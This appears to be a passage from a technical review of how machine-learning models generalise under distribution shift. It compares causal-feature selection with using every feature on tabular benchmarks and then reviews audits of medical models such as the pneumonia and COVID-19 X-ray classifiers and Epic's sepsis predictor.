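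- *Anticausal* features are almost certainly influenced by the outcome, and it is hard to argue for an influence in the other direction.

In the diabetes task, the model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the environments are racial groups. Nastl and Hardt labelled four features as causal: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity is only arguably causal because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. Diet and exercise are also arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. The six anticausal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol and stroke, which diabetes makes more likely. Health insurance is also anticausal, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

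| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

For each set of features, the researchers trained many kinds of model, including decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. The main results come from about 42,000 trained models.

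In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, within the margin of error. Models limited to arguably causal features came next, and those limited to strictly causal features did worst. Out-of-distribution accuracies spanned about one percentage point in the diabetes task and nearly 20 points in the income task.

Models using causal features started from lower accuracy and generally did not lose less of it in a new environment. The loss was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features in seven tasks. It was clearly smaller with causal features in only one task, predicting death in hospital. There, the model predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone, so it had learned almost nothing that could stop working in a new hospital.

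The comparison with strictly causal features is rather one-sided. A model that predicts death from five of 7,491 features lacks most of the information about the patient, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the more common outcome. The arguably causal set is a fairer test because it keeps far more information, and it gives weaker evidence against causal selection. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the loss of accuracy when the data changed was indistinguishable between models with arguably causal features and models with all features. The extra features made the models more accurate without making them noticeably more fragile.

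In the five tasks with anticausal features, those features alone predicted no better in-distribution than a constant answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly out-of-distribution. Yet adding them to the causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five, so a feature that is useless or harmful alone can evidently help when combined with others.

### Checks on the sorting

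Some of the labels are debatable, so Nastl and Hardt checked whether a few mistakes could have produced the result. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. These checks required another 468,000 models. In 15 tasks, no subset significantly beat the full set.

The exception was ASSISTments, a task in which the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Some subsets did better there, and all of them left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is one of the clearest examples of a cause in the study, so the exception doesn't help the case for causal features.

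Automatic methods did not find better features. Three algorithms that search data for causes found none in most tasks. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly an effect. In the eight tasks with enough training environments, invariant risk minimisation and similar methods never improved on ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

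Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the mathematical guarantee for causal predictors, but they doubt that ordinary datasets meet its assumptions. They add that social scientists rarely expect causal relations to be the same everywhere. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee, but much less in California.

They also suggest why using every feature might work. If environments differ only by covariate shift, the best possible classifier in one is also the best in the others. That classifier needs all the useful columns, and modern methods can come close to it on a table with a few dozen columns. This explanation would not apply to a strong concept shift.

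### Whether the causal features were the stable ones

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at charts in Nastl and Hardt's appendix that show how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between environments. They chose the three tasks where models using only causal features had done worst compared with models using all features: income, public health insurance and voting. The relation had changed most for many of the features labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, and age and difficulty seeing in the insurance task. It had hardly changed for many features outside the causal groups.

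Machlanski and colleagues conclude that some features were mislabelled or that unmeasured confounders had disturbed the relations. In either case, the features labelled causal were not as stable as the guarantee requires. The models trained on all features could also use stable features that the causal models had to ignore.

A simple simulation shows how much the stability of the other features matters. Machlanski and colleagues generated an outcome with the formula

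y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x stands for the causal feature, r for a group of non-causal features, b for their weights and s for the strength of their link to the outcome. They trained models with s = 1 and tested them with s = 1 and s = −1. The model with all features won when s stayed at 1, and the model with only x won when s changed sign.

If x and r are unrelated and average zero, the noise has variance 1, and b·r has variance v, then the causal model's squared error is 1 + s²v and the full model's is 1 + (1 − s)²v. The full model therefore has the lower error until the link between the non-causal features and the outcome has lost half its strength. In the earlier X₁ and X₂ example, the figure was about 60%.

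Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not testing whether features were stable before including them. The criticism is fair if the goal is to test the mathematical theory. But a developer who has no data from the new environment cannot run such a test there and can only rely on what experts believe about causes, which is roughly the situation Nastl and Hardt tested. Both groups agree that the assumptions behind the guarantee failed in these datasets, so they mainly disagree about what the failure implies for causal methods in general.

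### When a cause is missing from the data

Even a real cause can be a misleading predictor when there are unmeasured confounders. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that this is the main reason for Nastl and Hardt's result. They call the problem *hidden confounding shift*, meaning that an unmeasured confounder is more common or stronger in some environments than in others.

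They illustrate it with simulated data that show *Simpson's paradox*, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. The same thing can happen with hospitals. Suppose a drug helps patients recover, but hospitals with sicker patients prescribe higher doses and nobody records how sick the patients are. Let the recovery score be 60 + 5 × dose − 15 × severity.

| Hospital | Severity (not recorded) | Doses | Recovery scores |
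|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 50, 55, 60 |
| B | 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 45, 50, 55 |
| C | 3 | 5, 6, 7 | 40, 45, 50 |
| D (new) | 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 35, 40, 45 |

In every hospital, each extra unit of the drug raises the score by 5. But ordinary regression on the pooled patients from A, B and C predicts a score of 54 − dose, so the drug appears harmful. At hospital D this model predicts 47, 46 and 45, which puts the patients in the wrong order. The dose is a real cause of recovery and the only feature in the model, so restricting the model to causal features would not have helped. In their own simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for new environments made much the same mistake as ordinary regression.

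Extra information about each hospital can solve the problem. In the example, a hospital's average dose is always twice its severity, so a model can replace severity with half the average dose. The formula becomes 60 + 5 × dose − 7.5 × average dose, which gives exactly the right scores at hospital D. The average dose is a *proxy*, a measured feature that carries information about an unmeasured one, and doesn't itself affect a patient's recovery. Reddy and colleagues got a similar improvement by adding summaries of each environment's data, and a larger one by adding a separate proxy for the confounder.

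By this account, the non-causal features in Nastl and Hardt's datasets helped because many of them were proxies for influences missing from the data. For example, the policies of the state where people live might affect both their recorded circumstances and their chance of receiving food stamps, but the data do not include those policies. A model with more features can partly reconstruct the missing information.

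The evidence that this happened in the real datasets is less convincing than the example. Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift in eight of the tasks, and took the presence of all four as a sign of hidden confounding. For seven tasks they estimated concept shift at about 1.9 to 2.1. Their measure, mutual information, cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so these estimates must be too high. An identity also links the four quantities, and solving it from their other three estimates gives a concept shift between 0.02 and 0.42. Some concept shift therefore seems likely, but it may be much smaller than they report. Other changes could also produce all four shifts, such as a new population combined with a new rule for who qualifies for a benefit.

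Reddy and colleagues also compared the three sets of features on these tasks. The table gives average out-of-distribution accuracy.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Minimising error in the worst group | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
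| Penalising differences between environments | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, nearly all the benefit came from moving from the causal to the arguably causal features. For three of the five methods, adding the remaining features slightly lowered accuracy. Reddy and colleagues averaged over random settings, whereas Nastl and Hardt tuned each model and compared the best ones, so the two sets of results do not conflict directly. But they suggest that using every feature works best for a well-tuned model, and that leaving out features with no plausible causal role may reduce accuracy only a little.

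The table also shows boosted trees well ahead of the other methods. In a follow-up paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues attribute part of this success to an ability to infer groups of cases that remain stable despite hidden confounding.

### When a proxy stops working

A proxy helps only while it stays correlated with the missing cause. If doctors at a new hospital prescribe an average dose of 8 out of habit to patients with a severity of 1, those patients will score between 80 and 90, but the corrected formula will still predict scores between 35 and 45.

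Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, worked out when a proxy should stay in a model. In their example, an outcome Y has a recorded cause C₂ and an unrecorded cause C₁, and a third variable X serves as a proxy for C₁:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise  
X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

The two causes and two noise terms are all independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A regression on the recorded cause alone predicts Y as C₂, and a regression on both features predicts it as 1.5C₂ + 0.5X. The table gives the squared errors of both regressions if neither is retrained.

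| Change in the new environment | Recorded cause only | Cause and proxy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Average of the hidden cause rises by 2 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Hidden cause varies more (variance up by 4) | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Proxy becomes noisier (variance up by 4) | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The proxy helps a great deal when the hidden cause changes, and does harm only when something disturbs the proxy itself. Dropping it is better only if the extra noise has a variance above 2, twice that of the proxy's original noise. Causal features are not always safe either, because when the hidden cause changes, the model that uses only the recorded cause has a larger error than any error in the last column.

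Zuo and Wang propose a method that keeps or drops features depending on the environment. It learns from many training environments which input patterns accompany a broken proxy, then looks for those patterns in new, unlabelled data. The third and fourth rows of the table show a limit on any such method. Both changes raise the variance of X from 3 to 7 and leave the recorded features otherwise the same, but the proxy is valuable in one case and harmful in the other. Telling the two cases apart requires outcomes from the new environment or knowledge of what changed.

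On real data the gains were modest. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from four weather measurements, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Their method had a squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression. A method that uses only invariant features found none, so it could only predict the average and had an error of 47.4. A more flexible method, which adjusts every weight to the day's weather, had the lowest error, 30.4. Anchor regression did best on the training days at γ = 1, where it is identical to ordinary regression.

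The second test was to predict people's incomes in American states that had supplied no training data. Every serious method had almost the same error, between 0.613 and 0.617. The flexible method did no better here than choosing features. One version of it failed badly in Alaska, where the data were far outside the range of the training states. Its squared error there was 24.1, compared with 0.78 for ordinary regression.

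### A few labelled cases from the new environment

Developers often have a few outcomes from the place where they will use a model. Kostin and colleagues asked how much causal knowledge helps in that case. In their example, a developer wants to predict skin cancer from two causes and two groups of symptoms, and moves the model to a population with different skin tones. The developer knows that one group of symptoms will change but is unsure about the other. The two candidate models are one that uses only the causes and one that also uses the symptoms that may not change.

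Kostin and colleagues proved that the number of labelled patients needed to choose reliably between two such models is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' errors in the new population. Ignoring constants, a difference of 0.1 requires about 10 patients and a difference of 0.01 about 100. No method can do much better. Picking the model with the lower average error may need as many as 1/Δ² patients, or 10,000 for a difference of 0.01.

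Larger shifts tend to produce larger differences between the candidate models, so causal knowledge is most useful when the environment has changed a lot. It can then greatly reduce the data needed, because the developer only has to choose between a few trained models instead of relearning every weight. When the candidates are nearly equal, the choice is hard but matters less. These results are for linear models and assume plenty of data from the old environment.

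Causal knowledge may also help developers decide which new features to build. *CAFE* (2026) tests programs that combine existing columns into new ones, such as income divided by household size. The researchers trained models on American census data and tested them in other states and in a later year. In two of the three shifts, a program that chose combinations by their correlation with the outcome did worse than using the original columns. Their own program, which uses approximate causal structure, kept between 91% and 95% of its in-distribution performance. These results are compatible with those of Nastl and Hardt, who used the existing columns, because a search through thousands of combinations has many more chances to find one that works only in the training data.

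### Failures hidden inside the average

All these studies mainly report accuracy averaged over a whole test set, and a model can have a higher average while doing worse on most cases. Suppose 77% of patients belong to one group. Model A is right on 72% of that group and 60% of everyone else, while model B is right on 70% and 80%. Model B has the higher overall accuracy, 72% to 69%, even though it is less accurate on the larger group.

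Salaudeen and colleagues searched for such groups in standard benchmarks. Their method has four steps.

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the same data, and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each out-of-distribution case correctly.
3. Choose how many cases to select, and have an algorithm find a subset of that size for which the correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the subset is as low as possible.
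4. Check the correlation using models that played no part in the selection.

The algorithm gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, because trying every possible subset would take far too long. The researchers repeated the search for many subset sizes. The table shows the largest subset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Test data | Cases | Largest subset | Share |
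|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs of common objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wild animals at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The X-ray models learned from four collections to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and the test images came from a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.85 over all the test images but −0.83 in the subset of 50,000. The negative correlation weakened to about −0.5 with 55,000 images and disappeared with 60,000.

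### Could the subsets be cherry-picked?

An algorithm that searches for a subset of images with a negative correlation is likely to find one, at least for the models used in the search, because it can pick images that a model got wrong by chance. Testing the subset on separate models guards against this, because chance mistakes would not recur. The negative correlation also held when the models used for testing had entirely different designs from those used for selection.

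Salaudeen and colleagues compared their subsets with other selections of the same size. Random subsets of more than a few hundred cases generally had the same strong positive correlation as the full data. The cases that models most often got wrong usually gave a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets were not simply the hardest cases. Choosing the images that looked least like the training data didn't reproduce the pattern either. Subsets of different sizes overlapped much more than expected by chance, although the algorithm selected each one separately.

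Some subsets also made sense to people. At the new camera site, the algorithm tended to select infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden bobcats, and to leave out daylight pictures with a bobcat in the centre. Among the X-rays, it selected more from patients with certain disorders of the lining of the lungs.

One check supports the finding less well than the researchers suggest. They repeated the analysis with rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less. The X-ray result held up, but for the 60,000 slides from hospital 5, the ordinary correlation was −0.62 and the rank correlation was +0.28. Both measures were clearly negative for a subset of 15,000 slides, about 10% of that hospital's slides, so 10% is a safer estimate than 41%.

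Wrong labels might also explain part of the result. If someone labelled a diseased lung as healthy, a better model is more likely to disagree with the label and be marked wrong, so a subset with many wrong labels would penalise good models. The comparison with the most misclassified cases doesn't rule this out, because weak models often agree with a wrong label by accident. The X-ray collections also followed different labelling guidelines, so a model could learn one hospital's definition of "abnormal" well and score worse at another without relying on anything like a scanner mark.

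### How much the hidden subsets change

The subsets make accuracy on the line weaker evidence that harmful correlations are rare. Out-of-distribution accuracy can rise with in-distribution accuracy on the whole test set while falling on half of it or more. The overall pattern still holds, so someone who cares only about average accuracy should generally choose the model with the best in-distribution score.

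A negative correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy differs between models. In the example with models A and B, the model that was better overall was only two points worse on the large group. Each share in the table is the size of a group within which models with better in-distribution scores tended to do somewhat worse. The 77% for X-rays is therefore not the share of X-rays on which models failed.

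The subsets also do not show that causal features or special methods would have done better. Salaudeen and colleagues studied images and text, while Nastl and Hardt studied tables, so neither result directly tests the other. Zuo and Wang cite a different argument by Salaudeen and others, that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts leave the spurious correlations intact. This may well be true. If shifts in the world usually leave those correlations intact too, ordinary training is a sensible default. But if researchers have mostly collected mild shifts because the data were easy to get, the benchmarks make models look safer than they are. These datasets are not a random sample of the changes that models meet in use, so counting how many contain a harmful correlation cannot give a reliable overall rate.

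Part of the disagreement is about the word "spurious". Some researchers hold that a correlation is not spurious if it helps on average in new environments. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that it can still harm a particular group, such as patients with one kind of lung disease. A hospital that mainly treats such patients could choose the wrong model if it relied on average performance.

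## Audits of medical models in new hospitals

Benchmark studies average over many models and cases, so they rarely show why a particular model did badly. Researchers who audit a single medical model can look at the scans it misread, alter them, and find out how each hospital labelled its patients. Such audits have found models that relied on clear shortcuts, models that did badly partly because hospitals defined a disease differently, and models that lost very little accuracy at new hospitals.

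### What a fall in the AUC can mean

Most audits report the *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

The AUC is calculated by comparing sick patients with healthy ones, so it doesn't depend on how common the disease is. A pure label shift leaves the AUC unchanged but can greatly change the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of other patients. If 10% of patients have sepsis, 40% of the alarms are correct. If only 2% of patients have sepsis, 11% of the alarms are correct.

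Patients, scanners and definitions of disease can differ between hospitals, so a model's AUC can be lower at a new hospital even if the model did not rely on a shortcut. To show that it did, auditors have to alter the suspected cue or rule out the other explanations.

### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana University's network.

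Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%), and another network correctly identified an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. In the test, roughly 92% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other cases came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, therefore gives an AUC of 0.861. If one patient with pneumonia and one without are picked at random, this ranking puts them in the right order about 73% of the time and ties them another 25%.

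The network's AUC was much lower within each institution, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Networks trained at only one of them scored about the same (0.802 and 0.750). The 0.815 in Indiana was no worse. The fall from 0.931 therefore happened mostly because the original score was inflated, not because the network became worse at reading lungs.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each institution. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every dataset, but the researchers varied how many of the cases came from each institution. The second column of the table shows the score someone could get by knowing only a patient's institution, calculated from each institution's pneumonia rate.

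| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from institution alone | Network's AUC at both institutions | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on images from its training hospitals when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, but this advantage disappeared on images from Indiana. The lower scores in Indiana also suggest that the network had learned to use the hospital partly in place of real signs of disease, though this is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

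Removing the metal tokens described in the first section would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital might not help either. At Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the researchers noticed the visible differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

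Differences between hospitals in pneumonia prevalence, labelling and equipment all contributed to this shortcut. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled these images also counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The hospital was therefore a useful clue to whether an image was labelled as pneumonia, and the network could identify the hospital from traces its equipment left in the images.

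### COVID-19 models and the origin of their images

In 2020 several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built models the same way and traced much of their accuracy to how the teams had assembled the data (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The positive images came from an online collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The negative images were the NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had used, all taken before 2016, before the disease existed. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

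DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset in which all the images came from the Valencia region of Spain, though the positive and negative images still came from different periods and sets of hospitals. They trained a model on each dataset and tested it on both. Each model had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from its own dataset. On the other dataset, one scored 0.76 and the other 0.70, so taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

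Neither the labels nor the complexity of the models seems to explain the fall in accuracy. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal, whereas patients in published figures probably have visible lung disease. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Simpler models also lost as much accuracy as complex ones.

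The researchers then swapped the markers that show left and right between a positive and a negative image. These markers differed in style between the collections. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the estimate more. The model still gave the positive image an estimate of about 99%, so the marker was not the only cue. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the estimate, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

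Testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both places, a model can beat chance at both by recognising sex, without detecting the disease. An AUC of 0.76 keeps about half of the original advantage over chance, and shared cues like these may explain some of what remains. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

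### Estimating the fall without a second hospital

Developers often have no data from another hospital. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to estimate a model's performance at other hospitals using only the training hospital's data.

1. Train a model in the ordinary way and measure its AUC on new cases from the same source. Call this A.
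2. Shuffle the pixels within each image at random. This destroys every shape but keeps the overall mix of light and dark.
3. Train another model on the shuffled images and measure its AUC on other shuffled images. Call this S.
4. Estimate the external AUC as A − (S − 0.5).

A radiologist could not read a shuffled X-ray, so a model that can still predict the diagnosis from one is probably using traces of the scanner or its settings. The formula subtracts the advantage the model gets from these traces. The researchers applied the method to 13 datasets covering X-rays, CT scans, heart tracings, lung sounds and written hospital notes. For the notes, they shuffled the words and letters. The table gives some of the results.

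| Training data | A | S | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans of lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Chest X-rays from Boston, tested at Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays from Stanford, tested in Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Heart tracings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
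| Average over all the datasets | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the ordinary internal score was about 0.20 too high, and the estimate was about 0.04 too low. The models trained on shuffled data scored only 0.52 on shuffled data from other hospitals, so most of what they had learned was local.

The estimate was poor for the heart tracings, where it predicted almost no ability to generalise. Shuffling a tracing destroys the shape of each heartbeat but keeps the size of the voltages, which can be unusually large when the heart muscle is thickened. Some of the signal that the method subtracted may therefore have been real. Consistent with this, the shuffled model for heart tracings scored 0.60 on outside data, the highest of any shuffled model. The method can also miss shortcuts, because shuffling destroys the shape of a metal token as well as that of the lungs. The model trained on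 Stanford X-rays lost little accuracy elsewhere, so its ordinary internal score was a better guide to its performance there than the estimate.

### When treatment creates the correlation

In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned readable rules from the same data produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death.

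In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The correlation was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care and the extra treatment lowered their risk. If a hospital had used the prediction to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that made it true. The project's researchers rejected a neural network because they could not check whether it had learned the same rule or others like it.

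Nobody measured a fall in accuracy, because no hospital used the network to make these decisions. External validation on old records would probably not have revealed the problem, since other hospitals also give patients with asthma extra care. Using only causal features would not have helped either, because asthma affects the outcome both directly and through the treatment it leads to. Even deleting asthma from the data might not have been enough, because a flexible model could infer it from an inhaler prescription.

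Caruana and colleagues proposed a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features. Doctors can inspect and correct each part. On the pneumonia data, this model was about as accurate as the best models that people couldn't interpret. It again showed asthma as protective, but doctors could see the error and remove it. This safeguard depends on someone recognising that a pattern is wrong, which is easier with a few dozen named features than with thousands of pixels.

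Images can also contain traces of treatment. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. A network that detects these tubes could do well on treated patients at every hospital and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient in the emergency department.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records software company, released a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Epic trained the model, a logistic regression, on data from three healthcare organisations, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

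Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the 38,455 hospital stays in the study. At the hospital's alarm setting, the model raised alarms in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and about one alarm in eight was correct.

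Epic disputed the findings, partly over what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the disagreement in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of American public health agencies and excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients. The fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what the model had to predict.

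Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much timing matters when evaluating a model. They studied 77,582 stays at Michigan, keeping the hospital, the patients and the definition of sepsis the same and varying only which of the model's scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were correct |
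|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotics as a feature, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis, a problem called *label leakage*. Earlier scores also draw on less data, which may explain part of the fall in AUC, but at 0.47 the model does no better than chance when a warning would be most useful. As with the chest tubes, the correlation with treatment may hold at every hospital and still be useless for the model's purpose.

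Epic replied to this study that several organisations had published evidence that the model improved patient outcomes, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A model with a modest AUC could still improve outcomes, because its alarms may prompt staff to check some patients sooner, so this evidence doesn't show that the model ranks patients well.

The Epic sepsis model's AUC also varied between hospitals. In a 2023 study of nine hospitals, it was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and between 0.60 and 0.72 at the other seven. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Prevalence alone can't lower an AUC, so it is more likely that very ill patients without sepsis look much like patients who have it.

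*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's tools. For several tools, Epic's own figures were close to what outside researchers found.

| What the tool predicts | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in external studies | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 7 |
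| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 3 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 2 |

The averages combine very different results from different hospitals, and some of the differences may be due to which patients the researchers studied. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool included only cancer patients and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third, which covered more than 200,000 people aged 65 or older, found 0.82. People with advanced cancer are harder to rank because most of them are at high risk.

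### The second version of the sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that uses boosted trees and that each hospital can adjust with its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It did better than the old version at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90.

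This is strong evidence that the new version is better, but weaker evidence that it would work in an unfamiliar hospital. All four health systems had adjusted the model using their own records before the test, so none was fully new to it. The study can't show how well the model would do without that adjustment.

False alarms also remained common. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alarms or far too few. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, who made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, because the model's scores are unreliable before a blood count is available.

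Defining sepsis is still difficult. The study used the Sepsis-3 standard and counted an infection only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help create the label that makes the alarm correct. The researchers considered this a small problem because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched to the new model, and the hospitals had already been using alarms from the old one. The standard may also date sepsis too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians, who would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before patients met the Sepsis-3 definition.

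As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### Models that held up

Duke University's Sepsis Watch, a neural network trained on Duke patients, did well in a very different setting. In 2025 Valan and colleagues tested it on about 205,000 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The model's AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960.

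Those scores don't show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's model, because the patients and definitions were different. Emergency departments see many people with minor problems, who are easy to rank below someone with sepsis. The new Epic model also did best in health systems where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Even with high AUCs, most of Sepsis Watch's alarms would be false at many thresholds because sepsis was rare.

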